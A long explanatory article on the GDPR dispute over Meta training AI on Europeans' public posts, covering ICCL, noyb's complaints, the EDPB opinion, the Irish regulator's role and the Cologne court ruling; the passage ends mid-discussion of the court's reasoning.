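# The Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Meta's use of Europeans' personal data to train AI

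## ICCL, Meta and the European rules on personal data

In 2024 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it would train its artificial intelligence models on the public posts of its adult users in Europe unless they objected. It paused the plan at the Irish privacy regulator's request, then began training in May 2025. Whether EU law allows this depends mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data in the EU since 2018.

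Meta's opponents have taken different approaches. The Vienna privacy organisation noyb, founded by the campaigner Max Schrems, brought GDPR complaints. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, went to court. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) has focused mainly on the Irish regulator, which it considers too slow and too lenient, and on proposed changes to the law.

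### ICCL and its Enforce unit

Kader Asmal, later a member of Nelson Mandela's cabinet, announced the founding of ICCL on 30 June 1976. Mary Robinson, later President of Ireland, was a founding member. ICCL describes itself on its page *Independent and fearless* as a membership organisation fully independent of government. Many of its best-known campaigns have been domestic. It worked to legalise divorce, and it has repeatedly sought the abolition of the Special Criminal Court, which tries serious cases without a jury.

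ICCL has a unit called Enforce that investigates technology companies, advises legislators and goes to court. When it launched, it already had cases under way in four EU countries, including Ireland, and at the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), according to Irish Legal News' *New ICCL unit to take on Big Tech*. Much of its litigation concerns online advertising. For example, ICCL has obtained permission to bring Ireland's first class action, against Microsoft's advertising system.

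Johnny Ryan and Kris Shrishak speak for Enforce on the matters below. Ryan, its director, was a senior executive in online advertising, media and technology before he began bringing cases against those industries, according to his profile at digitalpolicy.ie. Shrishak, a senior fellow, researched applied cryptography at the Technical University of Darmstadt and leads ICCL's work on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, according to his biography at IHREC, the Irish human rights commission.

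### What happens to a post in training

Suppose that in 2019 a woman in Cork named Aoife wrote in a public Facebook post, "Third round of chemo done. Thank you Declan Byrne for driving me every week." Both people are imaginary, but ordinary posts like this raise most of the legal questions in the dispute.

To train a language model on posts like Aoife's, a company copies them into a very large collection of text and cuts the text into short pieces. The model predicts each piece from the ones before it. After each round of predictions, a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the correct piece becomes more probable next time. The finished model contains no file with Aoife's post, but it can retain traces of it. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language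 Models*, cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training text word for word. Larger models memorise more, and text that recurs often in the training data, such as a post that thousands of people have copied, is more likely to be memorised than text that appears once.

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". Aoife's post is personal data about two people. Leaving out Declan's surname might not change that, since anyone who could see Aoife's list of friends could probably work out who he was. Nolte and colleagues point out that personal data keeps its legal status after publication, so it doesn't matter that the post was public.

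Removing Aoife's post from the collection before training is simple if the company can find it. After training, there is no single place in the model to delete. The dependable method is to remove the post from the collection and train again from the start, which is expensive for a large model. Researchers have looked for ways to edit the parameters directly. Nolte and colleagues tried one on GPT-J 6B, a small model by current standards, to change a single fact, the name of the US president. The model gave the new name in response to the test question, and its answer to an unrelated question stayed the same, but it still gave the old name when a question on the same subject was worded differently. This example illustrates the difficulty but can't measure it, because it involves only one fact about a very famous man in an old model.

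Regulators disagree on whether a finished model is personal data. The Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities have said that it is not, because training turns text into abstract probability weights; on this view a model resembles a statistical report. Nolte and colleagues reply that the form of storage is irrelevant, since a JPEG of a face is personal data even though nobody can read the face in the file's code. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the data protection authorities of the EU and the wider European Economic Area, said in an opinion of December 2024 that regulators have to judge each model case by case. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying people through it is "insignificant", as Euronews (2024) reported. If the model is anonymous, Aoife's GDPR rights cover only the training collection; otherwise she can also demand that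 the company erase her data from the model.

### Legitimate interest, step by step

A company may use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds. One is consent, an opt-in under which the company uses someone's post only if that person agrees first. Meta relies on another ground, legitimate interest, in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. This allows an opt-out, under which the company uses the post unless the person objects. The company carries out the legal test itself before it starts using the data, and must be able to show its reasoning to a regulator. *Guidelines 1/2024*, which the European Data Protection Board (2024) adopted for public consultation, sets out three conditions for relying on legitimate interest, all of which the company must meet.

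The company must first have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated, and real at the time. Commercial interests can qualify, and the CJEU has accepted that improving a product may be a legitimate interest. A company that wants Aoife's post to build a specific AI assistant has a fair chance of meeting this requirement, but one that is collecting posts for a product it may think of later does not. In a similar example from the EDPB, a newspaper that compiles a list of former subscribers in case it ever launches a magazine has no legitimate interest in doing so.

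Next, using the data must be necessary, and the EDPB stresses that being useful is not enough. The company fails this test if it could achieve its aim just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on people. For example, it might be able to train an equally good assistant on posts with the names removed, on licensed text, or on posts from people who had opted in. A model learns almost nothing about how Irish people write from Declan's surname. The company's best answer is probably that these alternatives are less effective, because filters miss things and the people who volunteer are too few or too unlike everyone else. Outsiders can hardly check that factual claim without access to the company's own tests.

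The last step is to balance the company's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. In Aoife's favour, her post concerns an illness, the company is processing data on an enormous scale, and it is combining her words with other collections. Much also depends on what she could reasonably have expected in 2019. The fact that she made the post public favours the company but does not decide the matter. In another of the EDPB's examples, a firm prints marketing flyers with photographs that people had put on social media themselves, and the EDPB concludes that those people could not have expected this. Telling users about a new practice is not enough to make them expect it. Declan's case is stronger than Aoife's because he published nothing and may have no account through which Meta could notify him.

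The balance seems to tip against the company for this one post, but companies do not weigh posts one at a time. Most public posts are about football, holidays and lost cats, and the EDPB accepts a combined assessment where many people clearly share the same interests, though it says more intrusive uses need closer attention to individual circumstances. The company can also shift the balance with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties, including one listed by the EDPB, which is to let people object without any of the limits that the GDPR places on objections. The balancing test therefore includes deciding how much an unconditional opt-out should count.

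### Objections, health data and old purposes

Article 21 gives people a right to object because a company relying on legitimate interest does not need their consent. Aoife may object at any time on grounds relating to her own situation, and she need not explain them at length. The company must then stop using her data unless it can prove "compelling" grounds that outweigh her interests. This test is stricter than the original one, and the EDPB writes that a mere benefit to the company would not necessarily meet it. If her objection succeeds, she can normally have the data erased as well. Objection and erasure work far better before training than after. They also work better for Aoife than for Declan, because the company would have to search other people's posts for his name to act on an objection from him.

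Under the GDPR, health information is special category data, as is data on matters such as religion, politics and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and a company must meet this requirement as well as the legitimate interest test. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", and a company could argue that Aoife made her chemotherapy public. If she had also mentioned that Declan knew the ward from his own treatment, the argument would fail for him, because he made nothing public. In a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the CJEU ruled that when a company collects a set of data in bulk and cannot separate the items, a single sensitive item makes the whole set sensitive. If that rule were applied strictly to a training collection of billions of posts, legitimate interest alone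 would probably not be enough.

Purpose limitation bars a company from collecting data for one stated purpose and reusing it for an incompatible one. Facebook collected Aoife's post in 2019 to show it to her readers. Training a model is a different purpose, and whether it is compatible depends, among other things, on whether she could have anticipated it, how sensitive the post is, and what harm might follow. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* that the EDPB's December 2024 opinion on AI models left out both special category data and the compatibility of purposes. The opinion therefore gives regulators no common position on the two points where Aoife's post causes a company most trouble.

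### Why a regulator in Dublin leads

Every EU country has its own data protection authority. To spare companies 27 parallel investigations, the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. Meta, like many other American technology companies, has its main EU establishment in Dublin, so the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead authority for Meta across the EU. Someone in Lyon can complain to the French authority, but the case generally goes to the DPC.

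The other authorities can intervene in several ways. The DPC must send them its draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the DPC does not accept an objection, the EDPB settles the point with a binding decision. In urgent cases, another authority can impose temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months. Any authority can also ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question of general importance, as the DPC did on AI models. The process can also end in agreement. According to the *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), the DPC closed its inquiry into TikTok's transfers of European users' data to China in April 2025 after the other authorities had agreed. The one-stop-shop does not apply to courts, so a German court can rule on Meta without waiting for the DPC.

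ICCL complains that this system depends entirely on how hard the lead authority works. According to Silicon Republic's *Meta not fit to comply with data laws* (2022), Ryan told a committee of the Irish parliament in 2021 that Ireland had become a "bottleneck" and that the DPC had failed to resolve 98 per cent of the cases that mattered across the EU, a claim the DPC disputes. ICCL also pressed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to watch national regulators more closely. ICCL reports that after 16 months the Commission undertook to monitor the progress of every large GDPR case. When the DPC fined Instagram €405 million over risks to children, ICCL applauded the DPC for forcing a fix, but also wrote that other authorities' scrutiny had exposed problems in the DPC's work.

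### The 2022 letter on Meta's internal data systems

ICCL's main argument about Meta before the AI dispute was in a letter of 17 November 2022 to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's head of competition policy. ICCL wrote in response to the Digital Markets Act, a then new EU law that, among other things, restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from their different services. Ryan took the evidence in ICCL's *Meta's internal use of data and the DMA* (2022) from a lawsuit that had been running against Meta in Northern California since 2018 and from thousands of pages of newly unsealed documents.

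In that case the court had appointed a special master, an official who supervises the exchange of evidence. In December 2021 he ordered Meta to describe the common functions of 149 internal data systems and to name the parts of the business that used each one. Meta's lawyers answered in January 2022 with a 36-page table that stated 149 times that Facebook "has not previously compiled information responsive to the Special Master's Order". By then, Meta had spent a year on an internal review of its data uses.

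Meta's own engineers testified at the hearings that followed. When the special master said that someone must have a diagram of where the data was, a Meta witness replied that such diagrams are rare and that the code is often "its own design document". Another engineer discussed 55 systems that might hold data about the plaintiffs. He said each had a responsible team, but even that team's engineers might not know all the ways other teams used the data. Meta pointed to its controls, and its head of privacy infrastructure testified about two of them. ICCL objected that Meta's examples covered only processing triggered by a user's action and left out what Meta does with data for its own purposes.

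ICCL concluded from this that Meta was in breach of purpose limitation. A company that cannot list its purposes for using data cannot limit its use to them, and its users cannot anticipate what it will do. Ryan called the situation a "data free-for-all" and alleged that Meta also breached every other basic GDPR principle. He urged the Commission to obtain the register of data uses that Article 30 of the GDPR requires Meta to keep. If the register proved inadequate, he wanted the Commission to invite the DPC to bring a draft decision to the EDPB very quickly. He also asked the Commission to prepare for "structural remedies", which ICCL's press release presented as a suggestion that it might be necessary to break Meta up.

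A Meta spokesperson responded that the company had built one of the most comprehensive privacy programmes to oversee its use of data, and cited "extensive data controls" and significant investment, according to RTÉ's *Civil liberties council accuses Meta of misusing data*. The parts of the reply that RTÉ quoted did not address the 149 systems.

ICCL's best-known exhibit does not fully support its reading. Saying that Meta had not compiled the information is not quite admitting that nobody at Meta knew it, and lawyers resisting a demand for evidence have a strong incentive to stress how hard it would be to meet. The engineers' testimony is better support because it describes how the company ordinarily worked.

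The letter, which ICCL sent thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not concern AI, but its argument bears directly on training. If ICCL was right, Aoife's 2019 post may be in several systems whose teams do not know how the others use it. Meta has to find every copy that could reach the training collection to honour her objection, and it has to say what the old purpose was to defend the new one as compatible. Mistakes also last longer in training than in advertising. A company that discovers it has misused a post for advertising can stop the next day, but whatever a model has memorised stays there until someone edits the model successfully or trains a new one.

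The California documents cannot show whether Meta makes such mistakes in AI training. They date from 2022 and earlier, and a company that had never mapped its older systems could still build a separate training system that takes in only public posts and checks each against a list of objectors. But the documents do give a regulator good reason to ask for Meta's records before training starts, rather than accept an assurance that the controls work.

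## The 2024 plan, the complaints and the pause

### What Meta told the regulator and its users

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its large language model on content that adults across the EU and EEA had shared publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC (2025) later wrote that it had found "a number of issues" with the plan and raised its concerns with the company. On 22 May Meta began notifying users that a new privacy policy would take effect on 26 June and that it would rely on legitimate interest to use people's information to "develop and improve AI at Meta".

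Anyone who did not want this had to object. According to The Journal, an Irish news site, that meant following a link in the notice, filling in a form in which Meta asked for reasons, and entering a confirmation code sent by email. Meta said it would apply any objection it honoured "going forwards".

By then the DPC had obtained some changes. It told The Journal in May that Meta had delayed the launch after the DPC's enquiries. Users would get a notification in the app, more explanation, a dedicated way to object, and four weeks between the notice and the first training. The DPC also passed on Meta's assurance that it would use only EU users' public posts, not their comments, and nothing from the accounts of under-18s. These changes did not alter Meta's legal basis for using the data. The DPC described its enquiries as "addressed".

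The assurance about comments soon looked doubtful. On 10 June Stefano Fratta, a director in Meta's privacy policy team, published the company's defence of the plan, *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024). It listed public comments among the material Meta wanted to use. If a friend had written "cancer is awful, thinking of you" under Aoife's post, that comment would belong to the friend's account, and Meta might train on it even after Aoife had objected.

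### noyb's complaints

On 6 June noyb complained on behalf of users in Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Spain. It filed the Norwegian complaint jointly with the Norwegian Consumer Council. Two days earlier Norway's data protection authority had called the legality of Meta's approach "doubtful", as noyb (2024) noted in its press release.

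In Ireland, noyb asked the DPC to use its ordinary powers to stop the training. In its Norwegian complaint, it asked instead for an urgency decision, which would let the Norwegian authority act on its own territory without waiting for the DPC. noyb had little faith in the Irish route. It wrote in its Irish *Complaint* (2024) that its cases before the DPC had so far taken more than 16 months on average, and Meta's start date was less than three weeks away.

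noyb and Meta did not agree on what the plan was. noyb read the new privacy policy as covering almost everything Meta held, including private posts, abandoned accounts and tracking data from other websites. The only exception it found was private messages between individuals. It quoted the DPC's statement about public posts near the start of the complaint, but argued from the policy, which it considered the legally relevant text. That was a reasonable precaution. Fratta himself wrote that Meta expected to use other content later, such as people's chats with businesses. But it also means that parts of the complaint attack a broader plan than the one Meta had described to the regulator, and those parts lose much of their force if Meta kept to public posts.

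Noyb argued that Meta failed every step of the legitimate interest test. It said Meta had named a technology instead of an aim, and compared this to giving "airplane" as the reason for a trip to Paris. It also said Meta did not need to use every user's data without any time limit, since other companies had built AI systems with far less. On the balancing of interests, noyb cited the scale of the plan, Meta's dominant position, and earlier decisions that had rejected Meta's grounds for collecting much of the data. It also argued that making money is not in itself a legitimate interest. This is one of its weaker points, because the EDPB accepts that commercial interests can qualify. The comparison with other companies' systems is also incomplete, because it shows that a company can build an AI model without Facebook posts, but not that the model would handle, for example, colloquial Slovene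 as well.

The complaint about purpose is harder to dismiss. In its privacy policy, Meta gave the purpose as developing "artificial intelligence technology" for its own products and for third parties. noyb listed things this could cover, from photo filters and chat assistants to credit scores, hiring decisions and military drones. It included the drones for effect, but nobody can judge whether data is necessary for an aim that the company has not stated. Four days later, Fratta was more specific and named Meta's Llama models and its Meta AI assistant. If Meta had named these in the policy, noyb would have been left mainly with its second argument about purpose, that people had posted to take part in a social network and that AI training was incompatible with this.

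noyb also argued that Meta could not separate special category data from the rest. It cited Austria's supreme court, which had observed in another case that Meta's processing did not distinguish between the two. Simon McGarr, an Irish solicitor, had made a similar objection in The Journal in May: users' data probably includes posts about medical conditions or sexual orientation, and legitimate interest does not cover those. Restricting the training to public posts helps Meta with what people revealed about themselves, but not with what they revealed about others.

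noyb's most concrete evidence concerned the objection form. When it followed the link in Meta's email, it reached a login page. After logging in, users landed on their newsfeed and had to go back to the email and click again. The form then asked for their country and email address, which Meta already had, and for their reasons. noyb tried entering "no reasons given", and Meta approved the objection within 50 seconds. noyb concluded that Meta did not review the reasons and asked for them only to put people off. A second form covered data from outside Meta's services, but users had to upload a screenshot of an AI system's output containing their data, so it was useless for keeping data out of training.

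Fratta replied that people could reach the main form in three clicks, that it had fewer fields than competitors' forms, and that Meta was honouring every European objection. The two accounts may describe different routes, since noyb tested the email link and Meta also sent notices inside its apps. But Meta had no need to ask for reasons if it was going to accept every objection. The question may well have deterred people who thought they needed a legal argument, and Aoife might have felt she had to tell Meta about her illness to keep it out of the company's models.

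noyb's last main argument was that there was "no way back". Meta's form stated that a successful objection would apply from then on, which noyb took to mean that Meta would not remove anything a model had already learned. Fratta's account fits this reading. He promised that an objection made before training began would keep the person's data out of that round and later ones, but he offered nothing comparable to people who objected afterwards. "No way back" is a slight exaggeration, because a company can train a new model without the data. Still, the costs of a mistake were very unequal. If the plan was lawful, a halt of three months would only delay it, whereas if it was unlawful, the only reliable remedy after training would be to start again.

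noyb asked the DPC to prohibit the training without opt-in consent and to demand several documents from Meta, including its legitimate interest assessment and its Article 30 register of data uses. ICCL had urged the Commission to obtain the same register in 2022. According to noyb, an earlier version was four pages long.

### The 2023 ruling on Meta's advertising

noyb called the existing case law "crystal clear". It meant above all the CJEU's judgment of 4 July 2023 in case C-252/21, which arose from the dispute between Meta and the German competition authority. Meta had been linking people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The court held that legitimate interest could justify this only if Meta told users what interest it was pursuing, used no more data than strictly necessary, and did not override the users' own interests. FRA's *CJEU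 Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, reproduces the ruling.

The court held that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect the operator to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent, and that their interests therefore override the operator's. noyb argued that if people could not reasonably expect this use, even though they knew Facebook made its money from advertising, they could hardly have expected that posts going back to 2007 would be used to train AI in 2024.

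This is a strong argument about expectations, but noyb overstated the ruling when it wrote that Meta has no legitimate interest in advertising. In the passage noyb quotes, the court found that users' interests outweighed Meta's. That balance can be different for other uses of data.

Some of the differences favour Meta. The court's answer on legitimate interest was limited to data from other services and outside sites, as Truth on the Market's *The CJEU’s Decision in Meta’s Competition Case* (2023) stressed on the day of the judgment. Meta told the DPC that its AI plan concerned posts that people had chosen to publish. Personalised advertising also requires a profile of each individual, while a language model mostly picks up patterns that many people share. But misuse of data is harder to undo in training than in advertising.

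The part of the judgment closest to AI training is probably a shorter passage on "product improvement", another purpose that Meta had put forward. The court did not rule this out as a legitimate interest, but found it "doubtful" that it could override users' interests, given the scale of the processing, its impact, and what users could expect. That leaves Meta with a difficult case, though not the hopeless one that noyb described.

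### Meta's wider defence

Fratta wrote that Meta had sent more than two billion notifications and emails to people in Europe since 22 May. noyb put the number of users in the EU and EEA at about 400 million, which would mean around five messages each. This is good evidence that Meta did not hide the plan, but a notice sent in 2024 cannot change what Aoife expected in 2019.

Meta also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data, and claimed to be more open about it than many competitors. The comparison has some merit as a complaint about unequal treatment but little as a legal defence, because the competitors may have broken the law too, and noyb had already filed a complaint against OpenAI.

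Meta's best argument was Fratta's claim that without Europeans' public posts, the company's models would not accurately understand regional languages, local references or trending topics. This claim bears on necessity, and it is plausible because people write differently on Facebook than in newspapers or government reports. But Fratta gave no test results. To show necessity, Meta would need to compare a model trained on the posts of everyone who had not objected with one trained on licensed text and the posts of volunteers. Fratta instead accused unnamed activists of "extreme approaches" that would deny Europeans the AI available elsewhere.

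### The pause of 14 June

On 14 June, eight days after the complaints and twelve days before the planned start, Meta announced that it would delay the training. It wrote that the DPC had requested the delay on behalf of the other European authorities. The Hamburg authority supported the DPC's action, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. The British regulator, the ICO, which is outside the EU system, had separately asked Meta to pause and review its plans for UK users, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024).

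In a three-sentence statement, the DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta to pause", said that the decision followed intensive engagement, and promised to keep working on the issue with the other authorities. It did not announce a finding that the plan was illegal or an order to stop. Meta therefore had nothing to appeal, its opponents had no precedent to cite, and the company could return with a revised plan, as it did in 2025.

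Both noyb and the DPC can claim credit for the pause. In The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request*, Schrems attributed it to noyb's complaints. In its later account, the DPC mentioned only the concerns it had raised with Meta. The timing somewhat supports Schrems's account. In May the DPC had described its enquiries as addressed, and in June it asked for a delay, so something had probably changed in between. The complaints are the most obvious explanation, though doubts among other regulators, such as Norway's, may have mattered as much.

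Meta called the request "a step backwards for European innovation" and said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being because it would be a "second-rate experience" without local data. Schrems compared this to collective punishment and said Meta could launch its AI at any time with users' consent. He added that the commitment to pause was not legally binding because Meta had not changed its privacy policy, and that noyb's cases would continue.

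### The EDPB's opinion of December 2024

On 4 September the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, because the national authorities had no common position. The DPC asked when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, how a company can justify relying on legitimate interest to develop and then use a model, and what happens to a model if the company trained it unlawfully. The EDPB adopted its answers on 17 December as *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion is general guidance that national authorities must take into account when they investigate particular models, and it contains no verdict on Meta.

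Regulators have to judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. The EDPB said a company claiming anonymity must prove that the risk of recovering someone's data is insignificant, both when people analyse the model directly and when they ask it questions. Regulators should look for evidence such as tests against known attacks, including attempts to make the model repeat its training text or to find out whether a given person's data was in the training data. Failing to document the claim may itself breach the GDPR.

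How demanding this is depends on who can access the model. The EDPB contrasted an internal model, open only to employees, with a public one that an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. This is awkward for Meta, which said in June that it was training a model it would release openly. Outsiders can study the parameters of such a model for as long as they like, and the filters on Meta's own chatbot do not protect anyone from that.

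The EDPB confirmed that the GDPR does not rank its legal grounds, and it listed developing a chat assistant among the interests that may qualify as legitimate. It read the necessity test strictly, saying that a company cannot use personal data if a model built without it would serve the purpose. For the balancing test, it told regulators to consider factors including the company's relationship with the people concerned. It added that mentioning AI training in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean that users could expect it.

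The EDPB listed extra safeguards that could tip the balance back towards a company, including replacing real names with invented ones, leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and using it, and offering an unconditional opt-out before training starts. Meta's 2024 plan had some of these features. It gave four weeks' notice and, in practice, seems to have accepted objections without reviewing the reasons. But because the form demanded reasons, the opt-out didn't look unconditional to people filling it in, and it could only protect those who knew they were entitled to use it.

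The last answer concerned models that a company has trained unlawfully. Regulators can fine the company, order it to erase some or all of the training data, or even order it to erase the model, if that is proportionate. What happens to later uses depends on what is left in the model:

- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, the original breach may make the later use unlawful too. Regulators have to decide case by case.
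- If another company uses such a model, it should first make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully, for instance whether a court or regulator has found a breach.
- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the original breach should not affect its use.

The rule on anonymous models gives companies a strong incentive to argue that their models are anonymous. A company could train on Aoife's post unlawfully, prove that nobody can recover anything about her from the model, and perhaps keep the benefit. Regulators could still act against the original training, but they would find it harder to argue that deleting the model is proportionate, because deletion would do little for Aoife's privacy.

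The EDPB did not analyse special category data or the compatibility of purposes, two issues that noyb had raised in June, and both remained open. It only recalled the CJEU's rule in C-252/21 on mixed collections of data, and the court's requirement that people must have intended, by a clear affirmative action, to make their special category data public. It did not explain how to apply either to billions of posts. It said only that the rules on compatibility may be relevant and that regulators should assess them.

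European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups that includes noyb, compared the opinion to an inkblot test in *The EDPB's Rorschach Test* (2025), because everyone seemed to see what they wanted in it. Meta could cite the equal standing of legitimate interest and consent, the example of the chat assistant, and the value of an opt-out, while its opponents could cite the strict test of necessity, the warning about privacy policies, and the power to order a model's deletion.

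EDRi criticised the hurried timetable and the attention to legitimate interest, which it feared would let companies avoid asking for consent. Much of that attention came from the DPC, which had asked how companies should justify relying on legitimate interest. The EDPB listed factors for regulators to weigh but left them to decide how much each should count. The DPC soon had to make that judgement about Meta, which revised its plan after the opinion and submitted it again.

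## The start of training in 2025 and the German cases

### Meta's revised plan

On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training on 27 May, still relying on legitimate interest and an opt-out. *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) listed adults' public posts and comments as training data, which cleared up the previous year's confusion over comments. It also added people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant.

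Meta also wrote that the EDPB's December opinion had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". That is wrong, since the EDPB had given general guidance and had not assessed Meta's plan. Meta AI had launched in the EU in March, before any of this training, although Meta had said in 2024 that without local data it could offer Europeans only a "second-rate experience". Meta could evidently offer an assistant without European posts, though they might still improve it.

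Users now had about six weeks to object before training began, instead of four, and no longer had to give reasons, according to *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide by the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI). Objections that Meta had confirmed in 2024 still counted.

The guide told users that they could not object to the use of their conversations with Meta AI. But *AI hot mess* (2025), by Paulina Jo Pesch, an assistant professor of law at Erlangen-Nuremberg, reproduces a notice from September 2025 that lets them object, so Meta may have changed the form over the summer. According to the notice, Meta leaves private messages out of training unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI. For example, if Aoife writes privately to Declan about her treatment and he shares her message with Meta AI to get help replying, Meta may train on it.

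An objection after 27 May could not undo earlier training, but the Hamburg authority wrote that it would apply to future training. According to the German university RPTU's *Missed the meta AI deadline?*, the consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia thought that a late objection would protect only what people published afterwards, and that Meta could go on using their older posts. Meta, however, told a court in Cologne that it would leave late objectors' data out of future training, so that the information would fade from its models. If Aoife objected in July 2025, a model trained in June might therefore retain traces of her 2019 post, but Meta should not use the post again. Leaving data out of future training does not change models already in circulation. As noyb pointed out, anyone can download Meta's Llama models, so the company can hardly recall them.

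### noyb's cease-and-desist letter

On 14 May noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter, the first step towards court action that would bypass the DPC. The EU's Collective Redress Directive lets approved organisations, including noyb, ask a court to stop a company from breaking consumers' rights, and they need not sue in the company's home country. noyb argued that if it won, Meta would have to delete any model it had trained unlawfully, including models trained on both European and other data.

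Approved organisations can also bring a separate action for damages. noyb calculated that €500 for each of about 400 million European users would total €200 billion. This figure assumes that every user would be entitled to the same payment, so it is an illustration of the scale of the risk, not a forecast of what a court would award.

noyb's more useful number concerns necessity. It argued that Meta could ask for consent, and that if 10 per cent of users agreed, their data would be enough to learn European languages. That would be 40 million people. If each had written 50 public posts, Meta would have two billion posts, and it is hard to see why those would not teach a model colloquial German or French. The argument is weaker for small languages. In a country with 300,000 users, the same rate would yield 30,000 volunteers, who might write quite differently from everyone else. noyb also gave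 no evidence that one user in ten would agree.

Meta later told the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) that obtaining consent would be disproportionate. Asking for consent would have taken little extra work, since Meta was already notifying its users about the opt-out, but Meta would have lost the data of people who ignore such messages.

On 23 May, noyb's *Meta AI* (2025) stated that the organisation had not yet sued but was planning an EU-wide case. noyb does not appear to have filed one by December 2026.

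### The DPC's statement of 21 May

Six days before training was due to start, the DPC published a statement on its talks with Meta. The DPC had reviewed the new plan, collected comments from the other European authorities and made recommendations. Meta had responded with clearer notices, a simpler objection form that worked inside its apps and across Europe, and information on how to make all old posts private at once. It had also introduced filters on the training data and the models' output, and measures to remove identifying details from the data. It had updated its internal assessments, including those on legitimate interest and on whether training was compatible with the original purpose of the data.

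The DPC neither prohibited the training nor formally ruled it lawful. It did not say whether Meta's assessments were correct, and it did not mention special category data or people like Declan who appear in someone else's post. It required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked, and expected the report in October 2025. That would be late to discover a faulty filter, because training would have been under way for more than four months.

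### The Cologne court on legitimate interest

Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the higher regional court in Cologne for an interim order on 12 May. It asked the court to forbid Meta to train AI on consumers' published data on the basis of legitimate interest, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Failing that, it asked for a ban on combining Facebook and Instagram data for this purpose without consent. The application did not cover conversations with Meta AI, so the court did not decide whether Meta could use those.

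The court heard the case on 22 May and rejected it the next day. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, the judges examined the case only summarily, as is usual in interim cases. Meta had the burden of proof on necessity but only had to show that its version of the facts was more likely than not.

Meta easily established a legitimate interest. It had described an assistant that would answer questions in chats, help plan holidays and draft texts, adapted to regional habits. This description was much more specific than the phrase "artificial intelligence technology" in its 2024 privacy policy.

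On necessity, Verbraucherzentrale NRW suggested that Meta could train on anonymised or artificial data, or only on conversations with Meta AI. It also argued that Meta had to justify each individual piece of data. The judges answered that the EDPB had accepted legitimate interest as a possible basis for AI training, and that a court should not undo this by setting conditions nobody could meet. They saw no alternative that was reliable enough, and thought Meta probably needed these posts to adapt its AI to different regions. The Hamburg authority, which the court also heard, agreed on necessity in principle but had doubts about details such as number plates and credit card numbers.

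The court then divided posts by date. People who had published something since 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's original plan, had to expect that Meta might use it for training. The court found no such expectation for older posts and held that training went well beyond the product improvements users might anticipate. This finding is close to what noyb had argued in 2024, and it should have helped Aoife.

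She would have lost anyway, because the court gave so much weight to the opt-out. It considered that she could protect herself effectively by objecting or making her posts private, and that six weeks was long enough to decide. The judges acknowledged that average users could hardly assess the technical questions, but replied that anyone in doubt could object. They weighed this against Meta's interest, which they considered very important, partly because the AI Act aims to give the EU a leading role in trustworthy AI. The court's reasoning works reasonably well for people who read and understood the notice, but for everyone else it treats a failure to respond in 2025 as a reason to let Meta use their posts in a way they could not have expected.

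The court recognised that the opt-out doesn't help Declan, because only Aoife can object to the use of her post. If a kindergarten puts children's photographs on its public page, nobody can object, because Meta offers no opt-out for institutional accounts. The judges nevertheless considered the harm to such people fairly small, because the posts were already public and searchable, Meta removed some identifying details, and information that appears only once in a huge collection will probably not resurface in a model's answers. The last point fits the research on memorisation. The comparison with search is less reassuring, because Aoife can delete a post that people find through a search engine, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

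The judges also relied on regulators more than the record justified. Meta had adopted the safeguards in its talks with the DPC, but the judges described them as measures that the EDPB had developed over several months with Meta's project in mind. The court hardly examined purpose limitation, since Verbraucherzentrale NRW had not focused on it.

### Health data and the search engine comparison

The court's reasoning on special category data at first favoured the consumer organisation. The court was certain that the training data would include such information, and it quoted the CJEU's rule that a single sensitive item can bring a whole mixed collection under the ban on processing. It accepted that Aoife had "manifestly made public" her own illness by writing about it in a public post. But she could not waive Declan's protection, so no exception covered what she might have revealed about his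 health.

The court avoided the consequence by holding that the ban did not yet apply. It took this idea from a 2019 CJEU case on search engines. Under that ruling, a search engine does not have to check every page in advance for sensitive data, and the ban applies only once someone asks for a result to be removed. The Cologne judges held that Declan likewise had to "activate" the ban by asking for his data to be taken out of the post or the training collection, at least where Meta was not deliberately seeking sensitive information.

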